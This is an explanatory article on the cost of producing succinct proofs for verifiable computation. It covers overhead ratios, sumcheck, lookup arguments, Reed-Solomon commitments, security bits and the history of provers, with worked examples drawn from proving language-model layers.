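# Prover Overhead and the Practical Cost of Verifiable Computation

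## What a prover does and how its slowdown is measured

Verifiable computation is the branch of cryptography that deals with checking work done by someone else's computer. One party runs a program and hands over the result with a short proof that it is correct. Anyone who receives the proof can check it with far less work than rerunning the program. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a monograph by the computer scientist Justin Thaler, similarly describes the field as protocols that let one party guarantee to another that it performed a requested computation correctly. Most of the extra work falls on the party that writes the proof, which may have to do thousands of times as much work as the computation alone required.

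Usually, a weak client sends work to a strong server that it has no particular reason to trust. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg) describes phones and laptops that hand heavy jobs to rented machines, where a wrong setting, corrupted data, faulty hardware or malice can spoil an answer without the client noticing. Remedies other than proofs each depend on an assumption. Running the job on several servers helps only if they do not all fail in the same way, and auditing a small sample of answers helps only if errors are fairly common. Customers of AI companies are also in the client's position. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider could quietly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises, and the user would see only the output.

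### The parties and the proof

Suppose a housing cooperative stores a million electricity-meter readings on a rented server and asks for their total. Nobody would really outsource this job, since any laptop could do it, but it is small enough to show all the parts. The server is the prover, which runs the computation and produces the proof. The cooperative's laptop is the verifier, which checks the proof.

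An online book by eth-act, a project working on proofs for the blockchain Ethereum, divides the exchange into three operations. *Prepare* takes the program and returns a small public key for checking. *Prove* runs the program on an input and returns the output with a proof. *Verify* takes the key, the input, the output and the proof, and returns yes or no. An honest proof must always pass. A proof of a false claim must fail except with negligible probability, which is called soundness. The proof must also be succinct, so its size and the time to check it must grow more slowly than the program's running time. With a thousand times as many readings, the laptop's work would grow by much less than a factor of a thousand.

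A proof of this kind is called a succinct argument. The word "argument" means that soundness holds only against cheating provers with bounded computing power, so a server with unlimited power could forge one. If the prover sends a single message and answers no questions, the argument is a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). Any number of verifiers can check the same SNARK, so the cooperative could forward it to every member.

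The witness is the full set of intermediate values in the computation, all of which the prover must account for. Here it is the million running totals that the server computes to reach the final sum. Some authors use the word more narrowly, to mean the data that the prover claims to know.

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a large body of data. The server might send 32 bytes that bind it to all million running totals. If the laptop then asks for the 700,000th, the server has to open the commitment at that position by giving the value and evidence that it matches the fingerprint, so it can no longer substitute a different number. Commitments also reduce how much the client has to store, since the laptop can keep a fingerprint of the readings instead of the readings themselves.

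A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. With such a proof, the cooperative could prove its total to a regulator without disclosing any household's consumption, and an AI company could prove which model it ran without disclosing the model's weights. The abbreviation "ZK" is confusing because, as eth-act notes, much of the blockchain industry uses it for any succinct proof, including many that hide nothing.

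### Why checking can be cheap when proving is not

The list of running totals is already a kind of proof, since anyone can check each addition, but checking them all takes as much work as recomputing the sum. Checking a random sample takes little work but is nearly useless. If the server falsified one addition in a million, a laptop that checks a hundred at random will miss the fraud 99.99% of the time.

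The way out, in the framework that Walfish and Blumberg set out, is for the prover to encode its record so that a single error spreads almost everywhere. Polynomials do this well. Let the server treat its million totals as points on the curve of a polynomial of degree below one million, using arithmetic modulo a prime close to 2^128, so that the curve has about 2^128 points in all. Two different polynomials of that degree agree at fewer than a million points. If the server changes even one total, it gets a different curve, and a single randomly chosen point exposes the difference except with probability below

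10^6 / 2^128 ≈ 2^−108.

More algebra turns the statement "every addition was right" into an equation between polynomials, which the laptop can test at a random point in the same way.

The prover must commit before it learns the random point, because if it knew the point beforehand, it could prepare false answers to fit. In a SNARK, no verifier sends the point, so the prover derives it by hashing its own commitment, which has much the same effect.

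A proof system saves the verifier work by giving the prover more. An ordinary program discards a running total once it has computed the next one, but the prover has to keep every value, encode them all as a longer sequence, and commit to the result. The verifier will check only a handful of places in that sequence, but the prover cannot predict which, so it has to prepare them all. It also uses a kind of arithmetic that processors handle slowly.

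A cheating prover can repeatedly alter a false commitment slightly and hash it again, hoping for a question it can answer despite the lie. Bits of security measure how much work this would take. The *security strength* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, defines the term by the number of operations needed to break a system, which is about 2^128 at 128 bits and doubles with each further bit. An attacker with a million machines, each testing a trillion forgeries a second, would need roughly 40,000 years to break 100 bits of security but only about two weeks to break 80 bits.

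That 20-bit gap is realistic. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, explains that the advertised security of many provers depends on unproven mathematical conjectures. Researchers have since disproved some of them, so a nominal 100 bits might really be 80. He asks for 128 bits of proven security. More security typically means a larger proof and often more work for the prover, so a speed quoted without its security level is hard to interpret.

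### The overhead factor

The basic measure of a prover's burden is a ratio:

overhead factor = cost of producing the proof / cost of native execution.

Native execution means running the program normally, without producing a proof. Thaler likewise asks how much longer the prover takes than someone who reruns the program (*Measuring SNARK performance*, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture-capital firm). A ratio is easier to use than a raw speed because anyone who knows a program's normal running time can multiply it by the ratio to estimate the proving time. For this reason, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, urged developers in October 2025 to publish ratios instead of operations per second, according to Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes ZK/FHE Overhead Ratio* (2025). He acknowledged that the ratio still depends somewhat on the hardware.

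It depends on much more than that, as a hypothetical example shows. An unoptimised program takes 10 seconds on one processor core. A programmer rewrites it to take 1 second on the same core, which rents for $0.036 an hour and draws 10 watts. To prove the program's result, a company runs 100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 20 seconds. Each GPU rents for $1.80 an hour and draws 400 watts.

| Unit | Plain code | Best code | Proof | Factor against plain code | Factor against best code |
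|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock seconds | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Processor-seconds | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Energy (joules) | 100 | 10 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Dollars | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

So the company can truthfully advertise a slowdown of 2 even though the proof costs 100,000 times as much as the computation. The wall-clock figure is low because a hundred machines worked at once and the ratio doesn't include their number. Counting processor-seconds corrects for that but gives a GPU the same weight as a single core, although in this example the GPU costs 50 times as much per second and draws 40 times the power.

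The comparison is simpler when the program can also run on a GPU. Suppose it takes 0.05 seconds on one of the company's own. The prover's overhead is then a factor of 40,000 whether measured in processor-seconds, dollars or energy, because both jobs use the same chip at the same price (and, we assume, the same power draw). The wall-clock factor is only 400, which understates the extra computation. A GPU run is the natural baseline for a language model, which already runs on such chips, with the model in the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic for which, as Xia and colleagues observe, manufacturers build AI hardware.

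Real baselines vary as much as the invented ones. Walfish and Blumberg timed the multiplication of two 128-by-128 matrices. It took 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and 103 milliseconds with a software library that keeps every digit. Either baseline is fair, depending on whether the user needs exact answers, but using the second instead of the first divides any prover's slowdown factor by about 29. They note in a footnote that systems whose checking was reported to beat local execution had picked very slow local baselines. The cryptographer Ron Rothblum, presenting a prover for hash functions (the scrambling functions behind most digital fingerprints), says outright that his native baseline leaves out the processor's special hashing instructions and computes the hashes one at a time. Both choices can slow native execution and so lower the factor.

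The right unit depends on the purpose of the measurement. In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, Thaler proposes comparing the mathematics underlying proof systems by counting processor cycles on a single thread, without GPUs or circuits hand-made for particular functions, since almost any design can gain from those. A company paying for proofs will care about their cost in dollars on the best hardware it can get, including GPUs.

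### Costs that the factor leaves out

A prover could bring its overhead close to 1 by sending the entire witness as the proof, but the verifier would then have to redo the computation. For this reason, a16z crypto insists that any claim about speed come with limits on proof size and checking time. It suggests limits of 256 kilobytes and 16 milliseconds for the more demanding grades.

A machine can have too little memory to run a prover, however fast it is. *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups* (2025) plans the hardware for a rollup, a service that processes blockchain transactions in bulk and posts proofs that it did so correctly. The most demanding step of the proof needed about 140 gigabytes of working memory, so the study excluded every machine that had less.

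Some systems also need substantial setup for each program, and a prover for an AI model has to commit to the model's weights before it can prove anything about them. In *Full accounting for verifiable outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) argue that this precomputation should be added to the prover's and verifier's work, and that outsourcing makes sense only when the total is less than the work of running the program locally. Counting only the client's time, if setup takes *S*, each check takes *V* and running the program locally takes *N*, outsourcing saves time after more than *S* / (*N* − *V*) runs. With ten minutes of setup, a check of a hundredth of a second and a program that takes 10 seconds, the saving begins at the 61st run. A program that changes every week may not run that many times before setup has to be repeated.

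Each proof can also have a fixed overhead. Succinct, a company that sells proofs, warns its customers that tests on small programs are therefore a poor guide to performance on large ones. If every proof takes 5 seconds plus 1,000 seconds for each second of native running time, the slowdown is a factor of 6,000 for a program that runs for a millisecond, but almost exactly 1,000 for one that runs for ten seconds.

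### Waiting time and total cost

Latency is the time between a request and the finished proof. Throughput is the number of proofs a set of machines completes in an hour. The hypothetical proof above needs 2,000 GPU-seconds of work. The company's 100 GPUs can all work on one proof at a time and finish each in 20 seconds, or each GPU can work on its own proof and finish in 33 minutes. Throughput is 180 proofs an hour in both cases and each proof costs a dollar, but the customer waits a hundred times as long in the second case.

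Doubling the fleet to 200 GPUs could cut the wait to 10 seconds. The price would still be about a dollar, because twice as many machines would run for half as long. In practice it tends to rise a little, because some steps can't be split between machines and joining the pieces into one proof takes extra work. Lowering the price requires a better proof system, better software or cheaper hardware.

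Deadlines add a further cost. The *ZK-Rollups* study sets separate goals for finishing on time, avoiding a backlog at peak load and keeping the monthly bill low, and these goals conflict. A company that buys enough GPUs for its busiest hour leaves many of them idle the rest of the time, and if they work half the time, the actual cost of each proof is two dollars. If it buys fewer, its queue will grow whenever requests arrive faster than the machines can clear them.

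How much the delay matters depends on the use. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and the targets that eth-act lists require a proof within 10 seconds for 99% of blocks, from equipment that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. The targets don't include an overhead factor. An AI service can take longer to produce a proof, because it can send its answer at once and the proof later, as long as the customer can wait for the proof before relying on the answer.

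## Where the extra work comes from

To prove a computation, a prover first runs it and then does several more jobs on the record of the run. Proving one layer of a neural network involves all of these jobs. Suppose the layer receives 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, each as a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists form a matrix X, which the layer multiplies by a matrix W of fixed weights, also 4,096 by 4,096. It then applies a curved function, the activation, to every entry of the product Y = XW. The multiplication takes 4,096³, or 68.7 billion, multiply-adds, while the activation takes only 4,096², or 16.8 million, function evaluations. The activation adds almost nothing to the time of an ordinary run, but proving it takes several times as much work as proving the multiplication.

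*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for whole language models that runs on one GPU, and the layer here follows the same steps.

### Running the layer and writing it as equations

The prover starts with the weights, the input and an exact definition of the layer. Making that definition exact already adds work, because language models normally use floating-point numbers, and their results can change with the order in which a chip adds them up. A proof needs a function with a single right answer. Solberg therefore proves the computation of an integer version of the model, in which the inputs to each matrix product are whole numbers from −127 to 127 and every rounding follows fixed rules.

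The run produces the witness, which consists of X, W, the sums in Y, their rounded versions and the activation's outputs. For a real model, the witness is very large. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of lightweight fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Solberg's prover stores only the data that passes between layers and computes each layer's witness three times, first to commit to it, then to prove the equations and finally to answer the verifier's spot checks.

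Next comes arithmetization, which turns the layer into equations over a finite field. The field here consists of the whole numbers modulo the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion. Each entry of Y is a sum of 4,096 products no larger than 127², so it stays below 67 million and never wraps around p. Rounding needs more care. To divide an entry y by 2^k and round the result to c, the prover shows that

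y + 2^(k−1) = 2^k · c + remainder, with the remainder between 0 and 2^k − 1.

Among ordinary integers, only one c satisfies the equation. Modulo p, however, every number is divisible by 2^k, so for any remainder the prover chooses, some c (usually a huge one) satisfies it. The proof must therefore also show that c is small. A randomized search during Sable's development found false values that passed for one kind of rounding, and Solberg added a further check to exclude them.

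Modern provers treat the whole matrix product as a single statement. This avoids the obvious approach of writing one equation for each multiplication, which would take 68.7 billion equations.

### Committing to the values

For this layer, the prover commits to two numbers per output, the rounded entry of Y and the activation of that rounded entry, for a total of 33.6 million. It does not need to commit to Y itself, because X and W determine Y. The prover already committed to X in the previous layer, and it commits to the weights only once per model.

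Solberg's prover takes up to 8.4 million numbers at a time, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points. The results form a codeword of a Reed-Solomon code. The code's rate, which is the ratio of original to encoded data, is 1/2. The prover then hashes the encoded values in small groups and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only a few hashes remain. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last few are the commitment.

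For our layer, the prover has to produce and hash 67 million encoded field elements of four bytes each, or 268 megabytes. This is eight times as much data as in an ordinary run, which would only write 16.8 million 16-bit outputs, or 34 megabytes.

### Proving the matrix product

The proof of Y = XW uses a method that Thaler published in 2013, based on an operation we can call folding. Folding a list with a number r replaces each neighbouring pair (u, v) with (1 − r)u + rv, which halves the length of the list. After 12 folds with 12 random numbers, a list of 4,096 entries shrinks to one number. That number is a weighted sum of the entries, with weights that depend only on the random numbers. If two lists differ anywhere, their folded values differ, except with probability at most 12 divided by the size of the field.

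Let the verifier choose 12 random numbers for folding rows, which give row i the weight e_i, and 12 more for folding columns, which give column j the weight f_j. Folding Y in both directions yields a single number y\*:

y\* = Σ_i Σ_j e_i f_j Y_ij
= Σ_i Σ_j e_i f_j Σ_k X_ik W_kj
= Σ_k (Σ_i e_i X_ik)(Σ_j f_j W_kj)
= Σ_k x_k w_k.

Here x is the single row left after folding the rows of X, and w is the single column left after folding the columns of W. Folding reduces a statement about 16.8 million sums to a statement about one sum with 4,096 terms. Computing x, w and y\* takes the prover about n² multiply-adds each.

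Sumcheck handles the remaining sum. The prover folds both lists with an unknown t instead of a number and adds up the products, which gives a quadratic polynomial g(t). At t = 0 the folded lists contain the first member of each pair, and at t = 1 the second, so g(0) + g(1) must equal the claimed sum. The verifier checks this, picks a random value for t, and asks the prover to show that the products of the lists folded with that value add up to g(t).

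For example, if x = (1, 2) and w = (3, 4), the sum is 11 and g(t) = (1 + t)(3 + t), so g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. If the verifier picks t = 5, the lists fold to 6 and 8, and their product is g(5) = 48. A prover that claimed the sum was 12 would need a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. With a large field, the verifier will almost certainly pick another value, leaving the prover with a new false claim to defend.

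After 12 rounds nothing remains but one number from X, one from W and a claim about their product. The lists in the successive rounds have 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 entries and so on, fewer than 8,200 altogether, so the rounds themselves cost next to nothing. The total extra work is close to 3n², or 50 million multiply-adds, against n³ = 68.7 billion for the product. The proof adds less than 0.1% to the count. (Each of these operations takes longer than an 8-bit multiply-add on an AI chip, so the share of time is larger.)

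The saving depends on having many tokens. With m tokens, the native product takes mn² multiply-adds, while the proof takes about 2mn + n², since the prover must fold all of W however few tokens there are. The ratio is

(2mn + n²) / mn² = 2/n + 1/m.

The ratio of the prover's extra work to the original multiplication is 0.0007 for 4,096 tokens, about 0.01 for 100 tokens, and slightly more than 1 for a single token. Multiplying an n × n matrix by one vector takes only n² multiply-adds, so folding the matrix takes as much work as the multiplication.

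Language models generate one token at a time and multiply by every weight matrix for each token, but Solberg's prover avoids folding the matrices each time by waiting until the reply is finished. All the tokens are then known, and each position depends only on earlier ones, so the prover runs the prompt and reply through the model together in one pass. Every product then has a row for each position in the sequence, and the prover folds each weight matrix only once.

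### Looking up the activation

The activation function has no such structure. SiLU, which many current models use, contains an exponential, and no short equation over a finite field describes it, so the prover uses a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output. Solberg's table for SiLU has about 33,000 rows. A lookup argument proves that every input-output pair the prover used appears in the table. The prover also needs a lookup for each rounding, to show that the remainder lies in its range.

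Sable's lookup argument is LogUp, which Haböck introduced in 2022. Suppose the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5. Then, for a variable Z,

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side one per table row, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that row. If the prover had slipped in a 9 that the table lacks, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 9), and no count on the right could cancel it. The two sides would then be different functions, and a random Z would expose the difference. To look up pairs such as (input, output), the prover first merges each pair into one number with another random coefficient. (There is a trap here. Modulo p, exactly p copies of the same false fraction add up to zero. A long sequence through a large model can need hundreds of times p lookups, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller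 than p.)

Adding up the fractions is most of the work. The prover combines them two at a time in a tree, using

a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/bd

to avoid division, and then proves each level of the tree with its own sumcheck. Our layer needs two lookups per output, so the tree starts with 33.6 million fractions and has nearly as many nodes above them. Since Z comes from a much larger field than the data, most of this arithmetic uses larger numbers as well.

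Before building the prover, Solberg drew up a cost model for each kind of work on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. The table below applies the model to our layer. The first row treats each multiply-add in the folding as one term of an equation, which is only approximately right.

| Work | Quantity | Price per unit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding for the matrix product | 50.3 million multiply-adds | 0.055 ns | 2.8 ms |
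| Committing to rounded values and outputs | 33.6 million values | 0.23 ns | 7.9 ms |
| Lookups for rounding and activation | 33.6 million lookups | 0.15 ns | 5.0 ms |
| Total | | | 15.7 ms |

The H100's matrix units can do roughly 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds a second at their peak, which would finish the native product in 0.14 milliseconds. The overhead factor is therefore a little over 100. The true factor is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the witness and the opening of the weights, and Solberg's finished prover took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as his model predicted.

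The activation accounts for more than four-fifths of the proving work. Proving one activation takes about 19,000 times as much work as proving one multiply-add. In attention, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of lookups grows with the square of the sequence's length. A long text therefore takes more work per token than a short one.

### Opening the commitments and shortening the proof

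The sumchecks end in claims about single numbers, such as X folded in both directions. The verifier doesn't have X, so the prover must show that these numbers match the data it committed to. It uses random coefficients to combine its columns of data into one, then repeatedly folds the codeword of that combined column. Folding a Reed-Solomon codeword gives the codeword of the folded column, so the process ends in the number that the prover claimed. The prover commits to the shorter codewords along the way, and the verifier checks at 153 random positions that each one follows from the one before.

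Folding takes little work, since each codeword is half the size of the last. The prover does much more work when it returns to all the committed data, including every weight. The time needed to open the weights doesn't depend on how many tokens the model processed. When Xia and colleagues timed the openings for a fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the weights took about 11.5 seconds for any input from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time for everything else rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

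The resulting proof is valid but large. Solberg's is 135 megabytes for a full 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens. Recursion can shorten it. The prover treats the verifier's checks as a new computation and proves that they passed. Most of those checks are hashes. Solberg's original design required the verifier to compute 17.8 million of them, counting each call to the core of the hash function BLAKE3. He cut the number to 4.2 million by changing how the prover arranges and commits to its data. Proving these would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time for the main proof. He has built only this hashing part so far, so full recursion will take somewhat longer.

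### The operations that fill a prover's time

Sable commits with hashes. Many other provers use elliptic curves, whose points add together by a fixed rule. To commit to numbers a_1, …, a_n, such a prover computes

a_1 G_1 + a_2 G_2 + … + a_n G_n,

where the G's are fixed public points. This operation is a multi-scalar multiplication. The result is a single point that takes up a few dozen bytes, but each addition of two points requires about a dozen multiplications of large numbers, typically of around 256 bits. zkLLM, an earlier prover for language models, combines a commitment of this type with sumcheck and lookups.

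The number-theoretic transform is the finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform. It converts a polynomial's n coefficients into its values, or back, in a number of steps proportional to n log n. Plonk, a widely used general-purpose design, uses it throughout, together with multi-scalar multiplication. Hash-based provers use it mainly for Reed-Solomon encoding, and they also spend time computing the hashes in Merkle trees. Sumcheck provers instead make one pass through a large table in each round, halving its size.

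Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found that none of these operations dominated in all of them. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time for 1,024 tokens (36%), but computing the witness took the most for 2,048 tokens (44%). In Expander, which chains sumchecks through the network layer by layer, the sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time and commitments took very little. In ZKTorch, which uses elliptic curves and no sumcheck, committing took 56%. Doubling the speed of sumchecks could therefore cut Expander's proving time by about 40% but would not speed up ZKTorch.

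Expander can also run the same transformer block (one layer of a language model, including attention) with different commitments. Proving took around 14 seconds with elliptic curves and 9.3 seconds with hashes, but the hash-based proof was larger, at 6.6 megabytes compared with a little under 1 megabyte. The two versions also used different fields, which may explain part of the difference in speed.

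### Large, small and binary fields

A 256-bit field is convenient because one element can hold any number that comes up in a neural network without wrapping around. Elliptic-curve commitments normally require a field of about this size. But a processor that handles 32 bits at a time has to split each element into eight pieces, and multiplying two elements the simple way takes 64 small multiplications, plus the reduction modulo the prime. Storing an 8-bit activation as a field element also takes 32 bytes instead of one.

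Solberg uses 31-bit elements, which fit in one machine word, but their small size means that every equation needs a proof that it cannot wrap, and it leaves little room for precise numbers. His integer model predicts text somewhat less accurately than the original, and about a third of the loss comes from storing two of the quantities in attention in 8 bits. With 12 bits, the scores would be too large for their lookup table, and he estimates that the extra rounding would raise proving time by 30% for a sequence of 4,096 tokens and 68% for one of 16,384.

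The second source of extra work is security. The sumcheck for our matrix product fails to catch a false claim with probability up to 24 divided by the size of the field. In a field with 2 billion elements, that is about 1 in 90 million, which is far too high when a cheating prover can retry at will. The prover therefore keeps its data in the small field but draws the random challenges from an extension field with about 2^124 elements. Each of these consists of four small-field elements, so once a challenge has entered a table, each multiplication there takes 16 small-field multiplications instead of one. Much of the engineering in Sable goes into keeping the first, largest rounds in the small field.

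Binary fields go further and build every element from bits. Addition in such a field is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bit strings, and hash functions consist largely of XORs. XOR is awkward in a prime field. To prove one call of BLAKE3's core, Solberg has to store each 32-bit word as four bytes and look up XORs in tables, and the prover commits to 5,344 numbers.

Flock, the hash prover that Rothblum presented in 2026, uses a binary field to avoid this. On one core of an Apple M4 Max processor, proving the standard hash functions SHA-256 and Keccak takes about 170 and 245 times as long as computing them, measured against the generous native baseline described earlier. Flock is 10 to 40 times faster than Plonky3, a prover that works over prime fields. With ten processor cores, it proves 660,000 calls of BLAKE3's core function a second. Solberg's circuit reaches about 790,000, but it needs an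 entire data-centre GPU, and the figure excludes one final step that many calls share.

Flock is fast partly because it proves many runs of one fixed circuit, so it doesn't need the machinery that tracks memory in an arbitrary program. Rothblum describes it as a research prototype that is not ready for production. It would be poorly suited to neural networks, because the shortcut for matrix products relies on field addition matching ordinary addition, and in a binary field 1 + 1 = 0. A prover would again have to prove all 68.7 billion integer multiplications in our layer, representing each one as operations on individual bits. Binary fields look more useful for recursion, where most of the work is hashing.

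### The price of security and short proofs

The 153 spot checks in Solberg's proof are meant to catch a prover whose committed data is not close to any valid codeword. If such data matches each codeword in at most a fraction α of positions, one check misses the fraud with probability at most α, and *t* checks all miss it with probability at most α^t. The proof therefore needs fewer checks if mathematicians can guarantee a smaller α.

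The verifier tests only one random combination of the columns, so the errors in two bad columns might cancel and escape detection. Reed-Solomon codes prevent this through a property called a proximity gap. As Goyal and Guruswami (2025) describe it, in a family of combinations either all are close to the code or most are far from it. For a code of rate ρ, researchers had proved this for α down to √ρ, the Johnson bound. Many deployed systems assumed that it holds down to ρ, known as capacity, because that let them use half as many checks. The table gives the number of checks needed for 98 bits of security, ignoring the small safety margins that real systems add. A prover can add another 30 bits by a method described below.

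| Rate of the code | Encoded data per value | Checks, proven Johnson limit | Checks, if capacity were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 196 | 98 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 98 | 49 |

In late 2025, researchers disproved the strongest form of the assumption, which reaches capacity itself. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gives a detailed proof that for some codes the proximity gap also fails slightly before capacity, at a distance from capacity that shrinks like 1/log n as the codeword length n grows.

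Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, showed how to efficiently find all codewords near a damaged word, for any fixed margin short of capacity. For decades, the best method for general Reed-Solomon codes had reached only the Johnson limit. Jeronimo soon extended the technique to proximity gaps. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, simplified both proofs and credit a prize from the Ethereum Foundation and help from AI tools. These results don't contradict Kambiré's, because a fixed margin avoids the narrow zone where the gap fails.

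Provers cannot yet go back to fewer checks, for two reasons. First, Jeronimo's theorem bounds the chance of error by n^C divided by the size of the field, where n is the length of the codeword and C depends on the rate and the margin. If C were 10, a codeword of 2^24 symbols would leave only 8 bits of security even in Solberg's largest field, which has 2^248 elements. Second, the theorem requires a field in which one can add 1 to itself many times before reaching 0. Solberg's field qualifies, but binary fields do not, and researchers have ruled out a general guarantee of this kind for them beyond the Johnson limit. For prime fields, Dao, Kominers and Thaler have proved a more practical bound that goes slightly beyond that limit.

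Even within the proven range, long codewords weaken the guarantee. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, put the loss at 20 to 30 bits in many practical cases. Provers make up for it with a larger field or more grinding, both of which slow them down. leanVM, a prover for Ethereum, uses a 192-bit binary field, while Flock uses a 128-bit one. Chiesa and colleagues have the verifier combine two columns f and g as f(x) + (α + βx)g(x), with two random numbers α and β, instead of f(x) + αg(x), with one. For codewords of about a million symbols in a 128-bit field, this lowers the chance of error at this step from 2^−108 to about 2^−122. The change could let provers keep the smaller field, once someone has analyzed the security of a complete prover.

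Grinding is the other source of bits of security. Before it learns which positions the verifier will check, the prover has to find a number whose hash begins with, say, 30 zero bits, which takes about a billion attempts. An honest prover does this once, but a cheating prover must repeat it for every forgery it tries. Solberg's 153 checks give 73 bits under proven bounds, and grinding raises the total to 103. Each further bit of grinding doubles this part of the prover's work. Two more checks also add about a bit and require little extra work from the prover, but they lengthen the proof, and any recursive prover must then verify them. The data for the checks already takes up 76 of the proof's 135 megabytes.

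To reach the 128 bits that Kadianakis asks for, Solberg's prover would need about 205 checks. It would also need a larger field, because its sumchecks and lookups draw their challenges from one with only 2^124 elements. Building each extension element from five small elements instead of four would fix this, but each multiplication would then take 25 small multiplications instead of 16, in the part of the proof that already takes the most work.

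A lower code rate shortens the proof but gives the prover more work. Lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/4 halves the number of checks, but the prover has to encode and hash twice as much data. A common compromise is to use a high rate for the large first proof, where speed matters most, and a low rate for the last and smallest step of recursion. Solberg plans to do the same.

### The price of secrecy

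A hash-based proof reveals some of the committed data each time the verifier checks a position. This is harmless when the model's weights are public, but Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of his proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight of a secret model.

Zero knowledge closes this leak and now adds little work for the prover. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a method from the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to hash-based provers for about 3% more proving time. The overhead is small because VEIL treats the two parts of a proof separately. Most of the data goes only into hashes, and simple random masks are enough to hide what the checks reveal. The algebraic messages, such as the polynomials in a sumcheck, would need heavier protection, but there are few of them, so VEIL wraps them in a small zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's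 Claude models wrote out the argument for the proof checker Lean, which confirmed the main theorems and exposed one overstated claim, that a protocol hid its data perfectly when it in fact leaks a negligible amount.

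## From theory to the first working provers

By the early 1990s, computer scientists had proved that a weak machine could check the work of a powerful one. In the best-known result, as Walfish and Blumberg recount, the verifier reads only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. But producing and checching such a proof with the original construction would have taken thousands of years, and storing it would have taken more bits than the universe has atoms. Researchers built working provers about twenty years later, but for most programs these were still tens of thousands to millions of times slower than native execution.

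### How the prover's running time fell in theory

Theorists describe a computation as a circuit of S gates, each performing one addition, multiplication or logical operation. They state the prover's running time as a function of S and ignore constant factors. A time of O(S) is at most some fixed multiple of S, and a polynomial time is at most some fixed power of S, such as S³.

Researchers designed the interactive proofs of around 1990 to learn what a verifier could check in principle, so they allowed the prover unlimited power and named it Merlin. Even for easy problems, the honest prover in these protocols takes more than polynomial time, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation*. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), in which the prover writes out one long proof and the verifier reads a few places in it, had better asymptotic bounds. Their length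 was polynomial from 1991 on, and later versions reduced the prover's time to S multiplied by a power of log S, but the constants that these bounds leave out made PCPs unusable.

*Delegating Computation* is the full version of a 2008 paper that changed the goal to building a "muggle", a prover with no magical powers that runs in time polynomial in S. The prover begins with a claim about the circuit's output. Sumcheck turns this into a claim about the layer of gates below, then the layer below that, and so on down to the input, which the verifier already has. The prover needs no commitments or other cryptography. With an input of length n and a circuit d layers deep, the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. The verifier therefore saves work only if the circuit is wide and shallow, as it is when a computation splits into many parallel parts.

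A polynomial-time prover can still be too slow to use. Thaler (2013) notes in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* that a direct implementation of this protocol takes at least on the order of S³ steps for a circuit of S gates. His circuit for multiplying two 512-by-512 matrices has 2^28 gates, so S³ is about 2 × 10^25, which would take 600 million years at a billion steps a second. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had already reduced the time to O(S log S), and Thaler reduced it to O(S) for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. Removing the logarithmic factor, which is 28 for this circuit, together with using fewer rounds and leaner code, cut the proving time for this product from 9,759 seconds to 38.

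Thaler's gates add and multiply in a large finite field, whereas computers work on bits. A prover can represent each bit as a field element, but this multiplies the prover's work by a factor that grows with the size of the field. *Proving as Fast as Computing* (Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2021) avoids this factor. Its prover for any circuit of S logical gates is itself a circuit of O(S) logical gates. Earlier provers had relied, at least implicitly, on codes like Reed-Solomon, in which multiplying two codewords position by position gives a codeword of a related code. No known code both has this property and can be encoded by a linear-size circuit of logical gates, so Ron-Zewi and Rothblum devised a form of sumcheck that doesn't need the property.

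### What "constant" leaves out

A constant factor can be 10 or 10 million, and its size depends on what counts as the original computation. Thaler's 38 seconds is 6 times as long as evaluating the same circuit without a proof, 8 times as long as an ordinary program takes to compute the same product in the finite field, and 25 times as long as a program using floating-point numbers takes.

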